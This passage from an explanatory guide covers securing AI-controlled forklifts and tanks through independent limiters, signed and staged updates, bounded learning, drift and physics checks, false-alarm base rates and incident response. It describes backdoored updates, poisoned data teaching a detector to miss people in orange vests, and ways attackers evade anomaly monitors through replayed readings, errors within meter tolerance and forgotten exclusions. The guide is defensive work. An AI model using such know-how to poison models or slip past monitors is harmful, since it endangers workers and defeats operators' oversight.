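At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 4.2 metres to stop short of a person walking towards it. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 2.97 metres, which fits within the shortened range with only 3 centimetres to spare, so a cautious owner would set the limit lower still. With the forks raised, the truck brakes more gently, and the limit drops from 1.5 to 1.1 metres per second. The cap also has to be set somewhere the crafted message can't reach, such as in a separate motor controller.

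*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) supports this preference for small changes to a separate checking mechanism, arguing that they can be easier to make under pressure than changes to the whole system. Lowering a speed cap is among the simplest of these changes. The paper accepts, however, that a new kind of failure may force engineers to rewrite the rules the checker enforces.

The tank rarely needs an early patch, because its conventional controller can hold a safe flow while the AI system is off. A waterworks that can't stop pumping might have a stronger case for patching early, but its engineers should still do more than confirm that the flaw has gone. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, point out that an AI-generated patch can remove a crash and pass the existing tests but still break something else. Their method runs the old and new versions on inputs that don't trigger the flaw and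 looks for unintended differences. A forklift manufacturer could do the same with recorded journeys, comparing each brake command and its timing.

An independent limiter can shorten the wait when the flaw is in the driving model. If the safety case doesn't depend on the model, a few days of checks may be enough. In this example the flaw is in the limiter, so the full six weeks are needed.

### Signed updates, staged release and rollback

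A signed update lets the machine check where a file came from. The manufacturer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The machine recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they supply to others.

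The backdoored update in the IET's example would pass this check if the attacker added the backdoor before the company signed the file, so the owner still has to test the update. The truck should also reject old versions with known flaws, even though their signatures are valid, because an attacker could reinstall an old version to exploit its flaws.

In a staged release, the owner installs the update on one truck in an empty area, then on a few working trucks, and then on the rest. Each stage has to be long enough to reveal faults. If a new version causes a fault once in 500 hours on average, one truck running for 16 hours has a 3% chance of showing it. Ten trucks running 16 hours a day for a week accumulate 1,120 hours, which raises the chance to 89%. A fault that occurs once in a million hours will almost certainly not appear during these stages, so staged release can't replace the earlier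 tests.

ETSI recommends that developers give operators early access to model changes, for example through a beta version. It also requires operators to tell users before updating a model. A shift supervisor who knows that the trucks will take corners differently from Monday is more likely to notice if they behave unexpectedly.

Rollback, or returning to the previous software version, can be dangerous while the machine is moving. Suppose a forklift's new software stores fork height in centimetres and the old version uses millimetres. With the forks 3 metres up, the stored number is 300. After a rollback, the old version reads this as 30 centimetres, treats the load as low and allows the truck to brake hard, which could tip it over.

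*Patchlings* (2026) describes a way to patch a car's small computers while they run, but defers full support for withdrawing a patch to future work. It leaves open whether the system should also reverse the data changes the patch has made, and what should happen if the patch is running at the time. The forklift can avoid both problems by rolling back only when it is parked with its forks down, and then rereading its sensors. The tank's operator should switch to the conventional controller with a fixed setpoint before rolling back.

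Road vehicle rules already contain some of these precautions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to record that each update has passed verification and validation. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the vehicle must prevent driving during the installation. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, lists the ability to restore the previous version after a failed update. itemis adds that a failed update must lead to a safe state.

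A "failed update" in this sense is one that doesn't install properly. The Jeep software apparently installed and then caused trouble on the road. The manufacturer changed a policy on its own servers as a remedy while it developed a final fix. An owner should therefore ask how the supplier would deal with an update that installs correctly but causes problems a day later.

### Learning in use

The IET asked how the code's principles would apply to machines that adapt during use and wanted documentation detailed enough for engineers to repeat earlier tests after a modification.

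ETSI's text requires developers, data custodians and system operators to repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to continuous learning. But its recommendation to retest applies only to major updates, and a model that learns all day may change thousands of times without any one change being major.

The simplest approach is to treat everything a machine learns as a software update. Someone should test and approve it before it affects the machine's movement, unless engineers have already shown that every change the machine could make is safe. The table compares four ways to manage learning.

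| Approach | What happens to the original evidence | How poisoning could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | It stays valid while the conditions match those in the tests | Through the original training data, or a replaced model file |
| Offline retraining with approval | It covers only the old version, so the team repeats the tests on the new one | Through newly collected data, though reviewers can catch it before release |
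| Adaptation within fixed bounds | It stays valid for whatever engineers tested or proved across the whole range | Through live data, but only as far as the bounds allow |
| Unrestricted online learning | It no longer describes the model after the first change | Through anything the machine senses, with immediate effect |

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues against frozen models because, as conditions change, a fixed model either gets worse in unsafe ways or needs human intervention, which carries its own risks. The paper is right that conditions can change while the model stays fixed. In a warehouse, new racks or shinier packaging can make a good model unreliable.

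For most machines, though, the need for human intervention is acceptable. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of language models learning after release is that they lose their certification, because every test report refers to one specific set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). A warehouse, for example, changes slowly enough for the manufacturer to retrain the model every few months and test the result.

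*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes suitable precautions for retraining. The team keeps new data separate, tests the retrained model on a fixed set of scenarios, releases it gradually and keeps a version it can return to. If the scenarios changed each time, the team couldn't tell whether the model had become worse at the old ones.

Letting an AI system adapt within fixed limits suits processes that change too quickly for this. The tank's AI system might learn a single number, between 0.9 and 1.1, by which it multiplies its demand forecast. Engineers can test that whole range beforehand, and an attacker who feeds the system false demand figures can shift the forecast by at most 10%.

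Bounds are much harder to set for a neural network with millions of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region *T* around the current weights θ in which every possible model meets a chosen requirement:

for every θ′ in *T*, E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures the model's error on an input *x* with the correct answer *y*, E is the average over the original task, and δ is the highest average error the engineers will accept. If an update would move the weights outside *T*, the software moves them back to the nearest point inside. This guarantees that the average error on the original task stays within δ whatever data the model learns from, including poisoned data, though the guarantee is probabilistic when engineers estimate the average from a limited sample. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar correction to control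 policies after every learning step.

The method's weakness is that δ limits only the average error. Suppose δ allows the forklift's model to miss 1% of people, and people in orange vests make up 0.5% of the test images. Poisoned data could teach the model to miss everyone in an orange vest without exceeding that limit. The engineers would need a separate requirement for each group that matters, and they might not think of them all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on image recognition and language tasks, so their results don't yet show whether it works on a moving machine.

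A machine should not use unrestricted online learning for any function that people's safety depends on until there is more evidence that automatic recertification works. Online learning may be acceptable for choosing routes if an independent limiter constrains it. The safety evidence could, in principle, be updated along with the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes continuous assurance cases, in which operating data can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. This is a good use of operating records, but *Towards Safe World Models* finds little direct evidence that automatic recertification works for continuously updated systems of the kind it covers.

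### Drift and readings that contradict physics

Drift is a gradual change that makes a model less accurate. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for it and watch for both sudden and gradual changes in performance. On the forklift, one useful measure is how often the limiter intervenes. If interventions rise from two to six per 100 hours, the model may be performing poorly because of something new in the aisles.

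The owner should compare each month with the original acceptance tests as well as with the month before. An increase of 5% a month is easy to ignore, but it compounds to about 80% over a year. Running a frozen model on the same stored images each month helps to locate the cause of any decline. If the results change, something has happened to the model or its computer. If they stay the same while the truck performs worse, the cause is probably in the warehouse or the sensors.

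The monitoring software can become outdated too. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) notes that an anomaly detector may miss an attack because its model of normal operation no longer matches the plant. Simply retraining the detector on recent data is risky, since if an attacker has been active for a month, the detector would learn to classify that activity as normal.

Monitoring can check sensor readings against physical laws, which don't change over time. *PIA* (2026) explains that an attacker may keep each falsified reading within its usual range, but these laws link the levels, flows and valve positions in a plant. If the flow readings show 40 litres a minute entering a tank and 25 leaving, the volume should rise by 150 litres in ten minutes. If the level reading stays steady, either it or a flow reading is wrong, or the tank is leaking, even though all three readings might look normal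 on their own.

This check is only as precise as the instruments. If each flow meter may be wrong by 2%, the calculated difference between inflow and outflow may be wrong by 1.3 litres a minute. An attacker who stays within that error could fill 600 litres of free space in under eight hours. Comparing volumes over a whole shift won't reveal the attack if the meters are consistently wrong in the same direction, so the tank still needs its float switch.

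Such checks can miss many attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which rules that software had derived from a water-treatment testbed's data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The rules missed attacks on stages without meters and attacks that stayed within normal variation.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real sodium test loop, with artificial disturbances added to both. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of checks, the best detector caught every disturbed reading when flows oscillated in the simulator, but only 6% in the test loop records. The two processes differ, so the gap may not be due only to simulation. A buyer should still ask for results from a real plant similar to their own.

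No family of detectors in Blakely's comparison caught replayed readings at that false alarm rate, on either process. One detector that looked for sudden changes scored a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor's readings always fluctuate a little. Detectors that compared levels caught the frozen sensor easily, which is a reason to combine detectors that measure different things.

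An operator can test for a replay by making a small change to the process. If the inflow goes up by 2 litres a minute for ten minutes, the level reading should show the extra 20 litres. A simple recording made before the change can't show it, though a more capable attacker could calculate the expected response.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose an attack occurs once in 10,000 hours, and a detector checks the tank every hour. It catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. It will therefore raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches.

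| In 10,000 hourly checks | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| No attack | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99/(0.99 + 99.99), or just under 1%. This happens even with a working detector, because attacks are so rare that a small error rate over thousands of ordinary hours produces far more alarms than the attacks do.

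*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with this argument and cites measurements that Yang and colleagues took at a real security centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly flagged unusual activity that had a legitimate business reason.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Blakely calculates that a detector checking every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 29 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1% about three. False alarms may also come in clusters. In a tank example in *SRLR* (2025), the detector kept raising the alarm after the valve had closed, because the water took time to return to its normal level.

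The false alarm rate in the hourly example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Requiring two detectors to agree would achieve this if their false alarms were unrelated, since 1% of 1% is 0.01%. But a pump starting up might set off both, and an attacker would need to evade only one of them to prevent the alarm.

Automatic shutdown on every alarm would therefore stop the tank needlessly about 100 times for each attack it interrupted. On cost alone, that makes sense only if an attack would do more than about 100 times as much damage as a shutdown. Stopping and restarting can also create hazards, and an attacker who learned what triggers the alarm could shut the plant down at will. Hatami and colleagues conclude that decisions in safety-critical systems should not be based on detection alone.

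A float switch can still shut the inlet automatically, because it responds to the hazard itself. If the tank is nearly full, closing the inlet is right whether the cause is an attack, a fault or an ordinary mistake. An anomaly alarm is only indirect evidence of danger, so it should trigger a less disruptive response, such as switching the tank to conventional control for half an hour while an operator checks the readings. A hundred false alarms would then mean 50 hours of less efficient production in 10,000 hours, or 0.5%.

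CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, and warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It also suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. The base-rate calculation is a reason to be careful with that advice. Anomaly detection is worth adding because it can reveal subtle faults that a fixed setpoint would miss, but the fixed setpoints should stay.

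Staff often deal with false alarms by adding exclusions, which tell the software to ignore a known harmless pattern. Exclusions accumulate, as the title of *The Exclusion Ratchet* suggests, and an attacker can avoid detection by exploiting one that nobody remembers. Each exclusion should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

### From the first alarm to the restart

Staff investigate a serious alarm only after putting the machine in its safe state and helping anyone who is hurt. The company should keep a printed copy of the incident plan and a way to communicate outside the plant's network, since intruders may be reading the files and messages on it.

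Staff should preserve evidence before they clean or restart anything. Malicious code may exist only in a computer's memory, and switching the computer off can destroy it. If it is safe to leave the power on, a specialist should copy the memory before anyone switches the computer off. Physical objects can also be evidence. For example, a sticker on a pallet may be all the attacker used, and a cleaner could throw it away.

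CISA recommends a separate identity for the AI's actions and timestamped logs of its inputs and outputs. The log should also record the model's version and every intervention by the limiter. An attacker who controls the AI server may alter its log, so a copy has to go to another computer, where the server can't overwrite it.

Meanwhile, the plant may have to run without its AI. The tank can use its conventional controller at a fixed setpoint, but the forklifts need drivers. If a warehouse has 12 forklifts and three qualified drivers on a shift, it can run at most a quarter of them at once. The owner should know this figure before an incident and make sure enough drivers keep up their skills.

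Manual skill fades when people don't use it, and CISA adds that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed. It suggests teaching staff to check the AI's output against other sources, including their own senses. At the tank, an operator could look through a sight glass and compare the level with the number on the screen. Regular practice shifts without the AI reduce efficiency somewhat, but they also let staff check whether the written instructions still work.

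Investigators can replay the recorded inputs on a test bench, using a clean copy of the forklift's software, to find out whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

| Finding | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The clean copy makes the same mistake | A misleading scene or a weakness in the model | Stickers, reflections, new packaging and moved racks |
| The clean copy acts correctly | Altered software, a delay or failing hardware on the truck | Hashes, response times and processor load |
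| The recording doesn't match the real scene | A faulty or deceived sensor | The limiter's own sensor and other cameras |
| The AI gave the right command but the truck did something else | A fault or another sender between the AI and the motors | The motor controller's log and the brakes |

Sometimes the cause will remain unclear, as with the laser pulse and the reflection that Feng and colleagues compare. The investigation may take weeks, but legal reporting deadlines still apply, so the first report may have to list the cause as unknown.

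Before restarting the trucks, the owner should go through the safety case and mark each claim that the incident contradicts or the repair could affect. A new camera requires new detection tests, and a software change requires measuring response time again. The first truck then returns to work alone, at reduced speed, with a person beside the stop button.

If investigators still can't tell an attack from a fault, operators should restart the machine only with protection that works against both. If a reflection or a laser may have blinded a truck's scanner, for example, that protection could be a second sensor of a different kind. The truck should stay parked if the only remedy is to restore the same software and assume there was no attack.
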